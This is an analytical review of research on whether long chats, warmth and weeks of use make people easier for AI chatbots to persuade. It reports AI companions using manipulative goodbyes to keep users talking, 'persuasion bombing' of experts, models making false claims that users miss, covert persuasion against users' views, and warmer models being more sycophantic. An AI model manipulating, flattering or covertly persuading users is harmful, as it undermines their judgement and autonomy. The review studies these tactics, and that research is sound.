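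Later studies cast doubt on ego depletion itself. A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests had estimated an average effect of d = 0.62, which is fairly large for psychology. But when 23 laboratories ran the same experiment with 2,141 people in 2016, they found an effect close to zero (d = 0.04). A 2021 project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people found a similar effect (d = 0.06). Neither project measured persuasion, so they don't directly refute Wheeler and colleagues, but they make it doubtful that a few minutes of crossing out letters weakens anyone's self-control.

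Doing a dull task for a few minutes is also very different from chatting until three in the morning. A 2016 experiment by Steven Frenda and colleagues comes closer. They asked 88 people to sign a false statement that they had pressed a computer key they had been told not to press. On the first request, 50% of those who had stayed awake all night signed, compared with 18% of those who had slept. But some of the tired people may have known the statement was false and signed anyway.

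In extreme cases, people do come to believe a false claim they first rejected. Peter Reilly, a teenager in Connecticut, signed a confession to his mother's murder in 1973, a little more than 24 hours after the crime. He didn't believe he had killed her when the questioning began, but he came to accept his interrogators' account, which later turned out to be false. He was exhausted, but he was also grieving and, unlike a chatbot user, couldn't walk away from the police officers pressuring him.

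The closest parallel with AI is what researchers call "persuasion bombing", in which a professional checking a language model's work disputes its answer and the model responds with more and more rhetoric in support of it. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, said that the person may be persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, MIT Sloan reports. The difference matters because a radiologist who was only worn down may correct the mistake after a break, while one who was persuaded will probably repeat it.

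### Why argue with a machine?

People may also argue less with a chatbot because they see no point in doing so. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial opinion. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

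In pilot studies, people rated AI harder to persuade than a human. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. When a friend says evening runs are better, we object partly because we might change their mind. If people expect an AI never to change its mind, they have less reason to argue, and Tomaino thinks they become more open to its view as a result.

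This is the most direct evidence we have that people drop their objections when they talk to AI, and because the instructions to the model were the same, better arguments can't easily explain it. But it doesn't settle why people changed their minds, because the researchers varied whom participants thought they were talking to and didn't separately vary how much participants argued. People who find a claim convincing have less to say against it, so persuasion may have caused some of the drop in objections. Participants may also have had objections they didn't type.

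Zakary Tormala and a colleague, Lu, offer another explanation. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports their finding that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that the messages came from AI. People thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. On this account, users argue less because they see less to defend themselves against. *Reason* describes a debate experiment in which people agreed more with their opponent when they believed it was an AI. The researchers suggested that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But participants had to guess whether their opponent was an AI, and some may have decided it was because its arguments were good.

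The AI label doesn't always matter. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the conversations worked whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. People usually care more about a conspiracy they believe in than about when to exercise, which may be why they argue with anyone who disputes it. If so, Tomaino's effect could be largest for everyday advice from chatbots, such as what to buy and where to eat, and smaller for beliefs that people care about deeply. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

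None of these explanations requires a long chat. People can believe that arguing with an AI is pointless, or that the AI is impartial, before the conversation starts. A long conversation might even correct the first belief, because many chatbots give way as soon as a user objects, which shows the user that they can be persuaded. The impression of impartiality might last longer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot made people less inclined to think that machines lack human intuition and judgement. They trusted it more, even when its information was badly wrong.

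### Too much text or more evidence?

Chatbots write a lot of text quickly. When researchers compared GPT-4 with human persuaders on decisions such as going vegan, it wrote four times as many sentences and made more arguments, according to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025). It was also more convincing, which could be because people couldn't keep up or because it gave them more reasons.

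The contests between AI and champion debaters come closest to an answer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The debaters shifted ratings less than the AI did, so the researchers gave 43 of them around eight hours of coaching. These debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved someone, and read what the AI would have written instead. After the coaching, the AI still shifted ratings by 4.1 pp more than they did.

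When the researchers also slowed the AI down and made it write messages as short as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points.

| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Delay before a reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
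| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Lead over coached debaters | 4.1 pp | 0.0 pp | |

The figure of 5 claims for coached debaters is an estimate based on the finding that coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase.

The AI lost its persuasive advantage when its messages were shorter and came a minute and a half apart. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to counterargue, and few people could think of a reply to everything in a 300-word message. But the limits also removed two-thirds of the AI's factual claims. People therefore had both more time to object and fewer reasons to change their minds, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered.

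Other results also favour evidence over overload as the explanation for persuasion. People who talked to the constrained AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Both ratings were nearly 12 points lower, about twice the drop in ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Across 13 groups of conversations, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. But the groups also differed in other ways, since some contained crowd workers and others contained champion debaters or different AI models.

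The long messages also contained fewer claims per word than the short ones. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for the unconstrained AI and 350 for the constrained one, which works out to about two claims per hundred words for the first and more than three for the second. Readers could also take their time. An adult needs a little over a minute to read 294 words, and a conversation timed out only after four minutes of inactivity.

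But the number of claims can't fully explain the results. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only as persuasive as they were. If going from 12 claims to 37 adds 4.2 pp, going from 5 to 12 should add something too. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or adapted them better to what people said. Part of the 4.2 pp may also have come from length and speed rather than the extra claims.

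More claims can also persuade people for bad reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, like the students who preferred nine weak arguments to three. People were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Scrutiny does little against an invented figure that people can't check, so this doesn't necessarily show that they failed to scrutinise the claims. Knowing more about the issue helped a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among people who knew less about it and 5.4 pp among those who knew more.

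#### What was left after ten months

Attitudes that people form with little thought tend not to last, so if the AI had persuaded people by overloading them, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, so 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'.

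Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that people had evaluated the AI's claims less thoroughly. It is a fairly weak reason, because so little of either effect remained to compare. The confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 pp, or about 3% to 26% of its original effect. The interval for human persuaders runs from below zero to 1.9 pp, also about 26% of their original effect, so the AI's effect could have faded faster or more slowly than the humans'. The decay itself is much clearer, and it suggests that one 14-minute conversation seldom changes people's politics permanently.

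To separate the effects of overload and evidence, researchers could have an AI make the same 12 claims in short messages to some people and in long, padded ones to others. If the padded version were more persuasive, extra evidence couldn't be the reason. They could also test both good and bad arguments, since overload should help bad ones most, as distraction did in a 1976 study.

### From speeches to chats

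People reading a chatbot's reply can pause or reread it, which Festinger and Maccoby's students couldn't do while listening to the professor. Stiff and Mongeau describe an experiment by Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly in which people understood a difficult message better in writing than on audio or video, probably because they could reread it. Jeong and Hwang found that multitasking reduced what people took in more when they had less control over the medium. Extra time to think can also undo the effects of distraction. These findings suggest that a given distraction should weaken people's scrutiny less in a text chat than in a lecture. Voice chats are more like lectures, as are text chats in which the user feels they must answer at once.

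Control over the pace only helps people who use it. A user who is enjoying a conversation may skim a long reply and type "ok, go on". Pausing may not help either. Stiff and Mongeau describe five studies by Daniella Kupor and Zakary Tormala in which interruptions made people think more favourably about a message. One of the interruptions was a pause that looked like a video loading. Kupor and Tormala thought that waiting made people curious about what came next, although Stiff and Mongeau note that the pause may also have interrupted people's objections.

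The other big difference is that a chatbot answers back. A student who silently thought "but fraternities raise money for charity" kept that objection, because the professor never heard it. A chatbot user who types the same objection gets an immediate reply, possibly with facts about how little money fraternities raise. Arguing back can therefore make a chatbot more persuasive, because it reveals which point is holding the user back. This makes objections in a transcript hard to interpret, since a user who raises several and gets good answers may change their mind more than one who reads in silence and believes none of it.

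Absorption may carry over to chats better than distraction does, at least for people who role-play. Like Green and Brock's readers, they have a plot and characters, but they also write half the story. This could make them more absorbed, and a claim they helped write may feel like their own idea. But they can also ask the character how it knows something, which interrupts their absorption. Most chats about politics are very different from role-play. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

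## Whether a longer single conversation persuades more

Studies of distraction, stories and tiredness give reasons why a long chat might weaken resistance, but they didn't vary how long people talked to a chatbot. The most direct test so far is an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp randomly assigned people to chat for 5 or 15 minutes, then measured how well a manipulative message worked on them.

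### Five minutes or fifteen

The 1,160 participants, a representative sample of American adults, talked to Jessie, a companion character running on OpenAI's GPT-4. When their time was up, each sent a prewritten goodbye such as "I'm about to take off now". Jessie wished half of them a calm and peaceful day. The other half got a reply meant to make them curious: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Everyone could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

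A longer chat could have made this bait more effective, because people would know Jessie better and have more invested in the conversation. But people can be curious about a secret without any relationship with whoever is keeping it.

In an earlier experiment with the same chatbot, people who read the bait stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. The new experiment also found a large effect, but it was about as large after 5 minutes as after 15.

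Jessie's reply worked much like a probe message, so the test was whether the bait's effect differed between long and short chats. For time spent, p was .978, which means that if length made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as big as the observed one about 98% of the time. The observed gap was therefore tiny. The results for the number of messages (p = .861) and words (p = .375) were similar. The bait raised people's curiosity by 15 points on a 100-point scale after the long chat and by 18 points after the short one.

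An experiment of this size could still have missed a modest effect. Each of the four groups had about 290 people. If σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people in a group differ from one another, the standard error of the difference of differences is 2σ/√290, or about 0.12σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, researchers need it to be about 2.8 times the standard error:

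smallest reliably detectable change = 2.8 × 2σ/√290 ≈ 0.33σ

If people's times varied as much as in the earlier experiment, where the bait added 82 seconds, a third of a standard deviation is about 26 seconds. So the extra ten minutes almost certainly didn't double the bait's effect, but a change of 10 or 15 per cent could have gone unnoticed.

The experiment also measured whether people stayed in the chat, which is different from whether they believed what the AI said. In a sample of chats from the earlier experiment in which people had written back after a manipulative goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues found that 75% had repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite. Fifteen minutes is also short compared with the hours that some people spend with AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues think that much longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen other tactics,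 particularly those that rely on guilt. Someone who thinks long use lowers people's guard can fairly reply that the experiment tested the tactic least likely to depend on a bond with the AI.

### Conversation against a single message

More researchers have compared a conversation with a single piece of text. This tests length less directly, because a chatbot also responds to what people say. But if extra time with an AI makes people easier to persuade, several minutes of conversation should persuade them more than a text that takes one minute to read.

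*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that conversation with AI persuaded people 41 to 52 per cent more than text written by AI. Some people in Britain read a 200-word case for a political position, and others discussed a position with a chatbot. Conversation moved people 2.9 percentage points further than text when GPT-4o wrote both, and 3.6 points further when GPT-4.5 did, which implies that the text alone moved people by about 7 points.

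Two American experiments with 3,681 people found no clear gain from conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's opinions on immigration or on what schools should teach. People either read a general message, read one tailored to them, argued with the AI for six turns, or had a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change. Most versions moved people's opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Arguing with the AI was no more persuasive than reading the general message, and the motivational interview was often the least persuasive.

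Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, ran two trials of chatbots meant to bring people closer to the political centre. The second (Walter, 2025, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*) compared a chatbot, paid human persuaders and a written list of arguments about immigration. People enjoyed the chatbot most and felt it dealt best with their concerns, but it moved them no further than the human persuaders or the list did.

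| Study | Conversation | More persuasive than text? | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 7 turns and 9 minutes on average | Yes, by 2.9 to 3.6 pp | The chatbot could keep adding facts |
| Argyle and colleagues | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | Not clearly | Much the same in both |
| Walter | One short chat | No | The same list for both |

The studies may conflict partly because some were too small to detect the gain reliably. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 pp, so they would probably have noticed a gain of 3 pp. But their single message was much less persuasive than the British one, with an effect of only 2.5 to 4 pp. A gain of 41 to 52 per cent on that effect is about 1 to 2 pp, which they could easily have missed. Walter's trial had fewer than 300 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about a quarter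 of a standard deviation, so it could also have missed a gain of this size.

A better explanation may be that conversation helps when it adds information. In the British experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 pp more persuasion, so ten extra claims could account for a gain of 3 pp. In the American experiments, conversation had less opportunity to add information. Walter gave the chatbot the same arguments that other participants read as text, and Argyle and colleagues found that their messages and conversations made largely the same core arguments. The motivational interview was designed to offer no new information, which would explain why it did badly. The number of turns explains much less, because Argyle's conversations had six turns and the British ones averaged seven.

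The figure of 0.3 pp comes from comparing chatbots with different instructions, such as to give facts or to tell stories. These instructions changed more than the number of claims, so the figure doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

A conversation can also weaken the chatbot's case. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read a fixed statement on a controversial topic or debate the topic with a chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved noticeably towards theirs. If a chatbot concedes more with every turn, a longer debate may leave the user with less to disagree with and less reason to change their mind.

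*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how persuasive AI was relative to humans, and found no significant difference between eight comparisons that used single messages and four that used conversations. But this measure wouldn't change if conversation made AI and humans more persuasive by the same amount. And with only twelve comparisons, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful gain from conversation.

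#### Enjoyment, learning and trust

Walter found that people changed their opinions more if they said they had learned something new, had come to see familiar facts differently or trusted the source. Once these factors were taken into account, enjoying the chat didn't predict a change of opinion, though it should have if a pleasant chat lowers people's guard.

This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade people by being enjoyable to talk to. But it is correlational, and people answered these questions after the chat, when those who had changed their minds might say they had learned a lot to explain why. The result for learning is also less secure than the result for trust, because another regression in the same paper points the other way. And enjoying one short chat about immigration is different from being fond of a companion. Trust did matter, and a long relationship would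 be expected to build trust.

#### How long the change lasts

One month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 British study still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original change. Walter's first trial also found an effect one month after a six-minute chatbot conversation about American support for Ukraine. Walter ran the follow-up under a different account name and with a new design so that people wouldn't connect it with the original study and try to give consistent answers.

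Much less of the effect may last after that. In the later contests between AI and debaters, only 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI or professional canvassers ask people to donate to charity. When people made a new decision about donating four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect. These studies used different models and topics, so their figures can't be combined into a single trend over time. None of them compared how long the effects of long and short conversations lasted, so we don't know whether an extra half hour makes a change of mind last longer.

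### From one turn to the next

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had a chatbot encourage 480 people in Japan to eat regular or balanced meals. After five turns, people reread their own messages and rated how far they had accepted the argument at each point. Among those who talked only to the persuader, acceptance rose early and then levelled off, with no significant change from the third turn to the fourth or from the fourth to the fifth. If conversation gradually wore people down, we would expect acceptance to keep rising with each turn. People gave these ratings from memory, though, so the actual change may have been less smooth.

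Other participants were joined by a second chatbot, called Yuu, which played a fellow listener who also doubted the advice. In some groups Yuu accepted the advice on the third turn, and participants' own acceptance jumped then. In another group Yuu never accepted it, and participants' acceptance rose slowly. All the conversations had five turns of persuasion, so what happened during a turn mattered more than the number of turns so far.

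Some people also chatted with Yuu for five turns beforehand about exercise, sleep or cleaning. Among people who later saw Yuu persuaded, this icebreaker increased attitude change by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. This is the best evidence from a single session that a friendly chat about one topic can make later persuasion about another more effective. But it doesn't show that people became easier to persuade in general. When Yuu remained unpersuaded, people who had done the icebreaker changed less than those who had never met Yuu. The icebreaker may instead have given Yuu more influence, whichever side Yuu took. To test this, Sasaki and Inaba would have needed another group that saw Yuu remain unpersuaded but hadn't chatted with Yuu first.

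Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking people for their opinions during the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked after every message from GPT-5, usually over four turns. Of the 84 people whose opinions they traced, 44 barely changed their views. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then partly reversed the change. Some of that reversal may be chance, since anyone who happens to give an unusually high rating will probably give a lower one next time. Neither experiment found that people kept giving way at the same rate, although four or five turns are too few to show what happens after an hour.

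#### Hearing the same thing again

A chatbot that argues for an hour will probably repeat itself. In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty had students listen to the same persuasive message once, three times or five times. Agreement rose and counterarguing fell with a few repetitions, and then both trends reversed. Cacioppo and Petty thought that the early repetitions gave people more chance to take in the arguments, and that tedium then made them object. A chatbot can reword an argument every time, which may delay the boredom, but a user who notices the repetition has a new reason to resist.

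People seem to become more resistant when an AI keeps trying to persuade them and is often wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A partner, either another person who earned money for persuading them or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3.

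The quiz tested people's resistance to persuasion ten times in one session, once with each question. On the first question, people went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human partner. That gap shrank by about 1 point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's gap over human partners started at about 7 points and shrank by 0.8 points per question. People went along with human partners as often at the end as at the beginning.

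The fall was clear only when the AI argued for wrong answers. With Claude, it was 1.6 points per question for wrong answers and 0.5 for right ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. People also became warier of Claude after they had remained at least 80% sure of a correct answer while it argued against them. They then went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference (60.0% and 59.1%), which counts against the explanation that people who were sure of one answer simply knew more about the others too.

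We would expect this result if people stay vigilant, and the opposite if a longer session wore them down. But the quiz made vigilance unusually easy. People knew from the start that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", and they knew some of the answers themselves. People get no practice in catching a companion's mistakes when it gives sensible advice for two hours before making a dangerous suggestion.

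People may also have recognized the AIs by their style. Using another language model, Liu and colleagues found much more repetitive phrasing and rhetoric in the AIs' chats than in the humans'. But repetition doesn't easily explain the fall over the ten questions, because the share of words reused from a partner's own earlier messages grew faster for human partners than for AIs.

#### Simulated people

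Having one language model persuade another is a much cheaper way to study long conversations. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) ran six-turn conversations in which the model being persuaded played someone with a particular personality and scored how well the persuasion was going. Scores kept rising for the stronger persuaders and levelled off sooner for the weaker ones. Smaller models sometimes repeated their arguments.

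This shows that stronger models are better at finding something new to write on the sixth turn, but not that people would keep yielding to them. When Han and colleagues had five people talk to a persuader and then had a model imitate each of them, the persuasion scores for the real and imitated conversations correlated at only about 0.45. Moore and colleagues found that language models told to act as the person being persuaded failed to reproduce how real people's opinions changed. They built a better simulation by adding an explicit record of what the simulated person believed, and its conversations were rated about as humanlike as the real ones, although the judge was also a language model.

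### Why counting turns misleads

Even if, across thousands of conversations, those with more turns changed more minds, that wouldn't show that the extra turns were the cause, because people usually choose when to stop. In the 2025 British experiments, participants could leave after two turns without losing any pay, and most of those who stayed longer presumably found the discussion interesting or had more to say.

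When people choose when to stop talking, long chats can look more or less persuasive than short ones even if length has no effect. Suppose a chatbot moves open-minded people by 12 percentage points and stubborn people by 2, however long they talk. If the open-minded people enjoy the discussion and stay for ten turns while the stubborn people leave after three, long chats will look six times as persuasive as short ones. If instead the open-minded people are convinced by the third turn and leave, while the stubborn people argue until the tenth, long chats will look much less persuasive.

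The same problem affects a result from Walter's trial. In conversations with the AI, each additional argument was associated with 0.1 points less movement towards the centre on a seven-point scale. Walter suggests that extra arguments added little new information and put people off. That may be right, but people who kept objecting would also have heard more arguments than people who were quickly convinced, so their resistance could be the reason for the extra arguments.

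The chatbot's style can also change the number of turns. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) compared two versions of a persuasive chatbot, one of which adapted to signals from people's bodies. People rated the adaptive version as more persuasive, but its conversations were 0.77 turns shorter on average. It also asked fewer questions, which may be why people replied less often. Someone who compared only long and short conversations might conclude that brevity was persuasive. Turns also vary in how much they contain. The AI that had to write at human speed and length had as many turns as the unrestricted one but persuaded people less.

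Researchers can avoid self-selection by assigning the length of the chat at random, as De Freitas and colleagues did. This measures how length affects the average participant, but it may affect people who choose to talk for three hours differently. Those people may be lonelier or more easily absorbed, or may just have more free time. If a long chat weakens resistance mainly in people like them, an experiment in which a cross-section of the public chats for fifteen minutes could easily miss the effect.

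## Whether weeks of use and attachment add to influence

Few people grow attached to a chatbot in fifteen minutes, but two recent trials followed people for weeks. In one, researchers varied a chatbot's warmth and measured how attached its users became. In the other, a chatbot argued against its users' views on an economic policy without telling them it was trying to persuade them.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

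For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults in spring 2025 to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and shared more about itself as the chats went on. The coldest was formal and impersonal. They also randomly assigned people to either discuss personal matters, such as health and relationships, or debate British policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had one chat and answered more questions a month later.

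Developers usually make a chatbot warm by giving it written instructions, but users can undo these by asking it to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it produces each word. The researchers took thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one impersonal, and used them to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector at one of the middle layers makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes impersonal replies more likely:

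new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength of the change. The five versions had values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. To check that users couldn't override the setting, the researchers simulated people who asked the chatbot partway through to act like a close friend or more like a tool. The steered model's friendliness changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models that relied on written instructions.

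#### Less appeal, more sadness at parting

After the first session, people rated the warm versions (those with λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. People found warm and cold versions about equally helpful all month.

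But users of the warm versions were more attached. They reported 6.0 points more sadness when the week's conversations ended and felt 10.3 points better understood. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance on the chatbot and 5.8 points higher on interest in having an AI companion in future. Most of these effects were largest at a λ of 0.5, since people found the warmest version a bit too warm. Ordinary chatbots may already be close to that level. When the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models for friendliness, the typical model released in 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28.

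Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits that people keep after they stop enjoying them. Over the month, people became sadder at parting with the chatbot and felt less understood by it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, though, when they knew they were about to lose the chatbot. The researchers also estimate that 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That estimate is based only on the direction of each person's trends, not their size, so it could include someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point and who felt a little sad on the last day.

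Participants' behavior gives some support to what they reported. At the end, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them leave or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high after a month of chats as after one chat. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to a month or a single chat, so the groups may have differed from the start. Within the month-long trial, the warm versions didn't get more goodbyes than the cold ones on average, because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

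#### Reliance

Sadness at parting is weak evidence of whether someone believes what a chatbot tells them. Reliance is more relevant, but Kirk and colleagues measured it by combining people's ratings of how much they wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Only the second rating involves doing what the chatbot suggested, and even that may be sensible and not a sign of weaker resistance to persuasion, as when someone with a toothache takes a chatbot's advice to see a dentist.

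The topic affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed personal matters reported 8.6 points more reliance than those who debated policy. Much of this gap may arise because people can try advice about a difficult boss the next morning, while a chat about rail ownership gives them nothing similar to act on. But that alone doesn't explain why the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Over the same weeks, helpfulness ratings for the personal chats fell relative to those for the policy chats. Relying more on a chatbot while finding it less helpful is consistent with a loss of judgement, although people may also have needed several weeks to put earlier advice into practice.

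The warm versions were probably more sycophantic too. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. So participants may have become attached to the warm versions partly because those versions agreed with them.

### What people came to believe

The month did change people's beliefs about AI itself. By the end, users of the warm versions were 4.9 points more inclined than users of the cold ones to think AI systems are conscious or have feelings, although most people still thought AI wasn't conscious. In the group that had one chat, the difference was only 0.9 points and could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated contact before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole.

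That may be right, but the two groups answered at different times. The first group answered straight after their last chat, and the second answered a month after their only one, by which time any effect could have faded. In one of the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of a single chat's effect remained after a month. If a first warm chat had shifted beliefs about consciousness by 2.5 points and that shift had faded at the same rate, about 1 point would have remained, which is roughly what the researchers found.

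Even if the change did take weeks, people may have scrutinised the chatbot as closely at the end as at the beginning. The warm versions talked as if they had feelings for twenty sessions, so their users encountered far more of this talk than people who had one chat. Such talk is poor evidence of consciousness, but someone who gives each remark the same small weight will still shift their view more after hundreds of remarks than after ten. To show that resistance weakened, the researchers would have had to show that the same remark had a bigger effect in week four than in week one.

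The trial did collect data that could test this on other subjects. In the policy debates, the chatbot always argued for a proposal, and people rated their support before and after each debate. Every week, participants also discussed with the chatbot a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues leave the results on influence for a separate paper, and the first paper reports no changes in political attitudes. If the debates moved people more in the fourth week than in the first, and the increase was larger for the warm versions, attachment would be a likely cause. Another possible cause is the order of topics, because people chose from a list of 25 and may have started with those they had the firmest opinions on.

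### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used the same kind of chatbot without the hidden arguments. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

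| Group | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments for eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 pp |
| Ordinary chatbot, then one open attempt | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 pp |

One open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the 0.034 shift from eight weeks of hidden argument. If opinions follow a bell curve, the larger shift would move the average person above 64% of people, and the smaller one would move them just above 51%.

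The trial was large enough to make this contrast convincing. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. In that case, the hidden arguments could have had no effect or an effect of up to about 0.12, but an effect of 0.36 is very unlikely.

#### Resistant, or seldom exposed?

The result can be read as support for the view that users stay vigilant, since eight weeks with a chatbot set up to argue covertly against their opinion of a policy barely changed that opinion. But the hidden arguments could only affect people who brought up the policy. Someone who used the chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might never have read one, or, in Chen and colleagues' terms, never have received the message.

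The average shift across a group is the share of people who met the arguments multiplied by the average shift among those people. An average of 0.034 could therefore come about in very different ways:

| Share who met the hidden arguments | Average shift among them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 standard deviations |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

The average effect could be small because the hidden arguments were weak or because few users raised the subject. If every user raised it, the hidden arguments had a tenth of the effect that the open conversation had on the third group. If only a tenth of users did, the hidden arguments may have worked about as well on them as the open conversation did on everyone in the third group.

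People probably don't often ask chatbots about the merits of an economic policy. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) invited Americans to talk to an AI assistant about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Even when invited to discuss inflation, most asked about their own household budgets.

People in the third group changed their answers on the same policy by 21 points even though the chatbot was openly trying to persuade them, which also counts against the idea that these users were simply hard to persuade. People may be open-minded in a debate but wary of uninvited opinions in a chat about something else, which would be a useful kind of vigilance. But the hidden arguments may also have been weaker, because a chatbot that has to stay inconspicuous can't produce a page of facts about tax policy. Shopping chatbots also sold less when researchers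 told them to hide their intent. Some of the effect of what people read in the first weeks may also have worn off by the eighth.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy because chatbots can't force their users into an openly persuasive conversation. This holds whether users resisted the hidden arguments or never saw them. But an AI companion that argued against its user's medication would have many chances to persuade the user if they discussed it with the companion every night.

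#### The missing comparison

The trial doesn't show whether weeks of use weaken resistance, because none of the three groups had the open conversation without first using the chatbot. It gives the effect of a persuasive message after long use (0.36) but not after little or no use, so the difference between them, which would measure weakening, can't be calculated.

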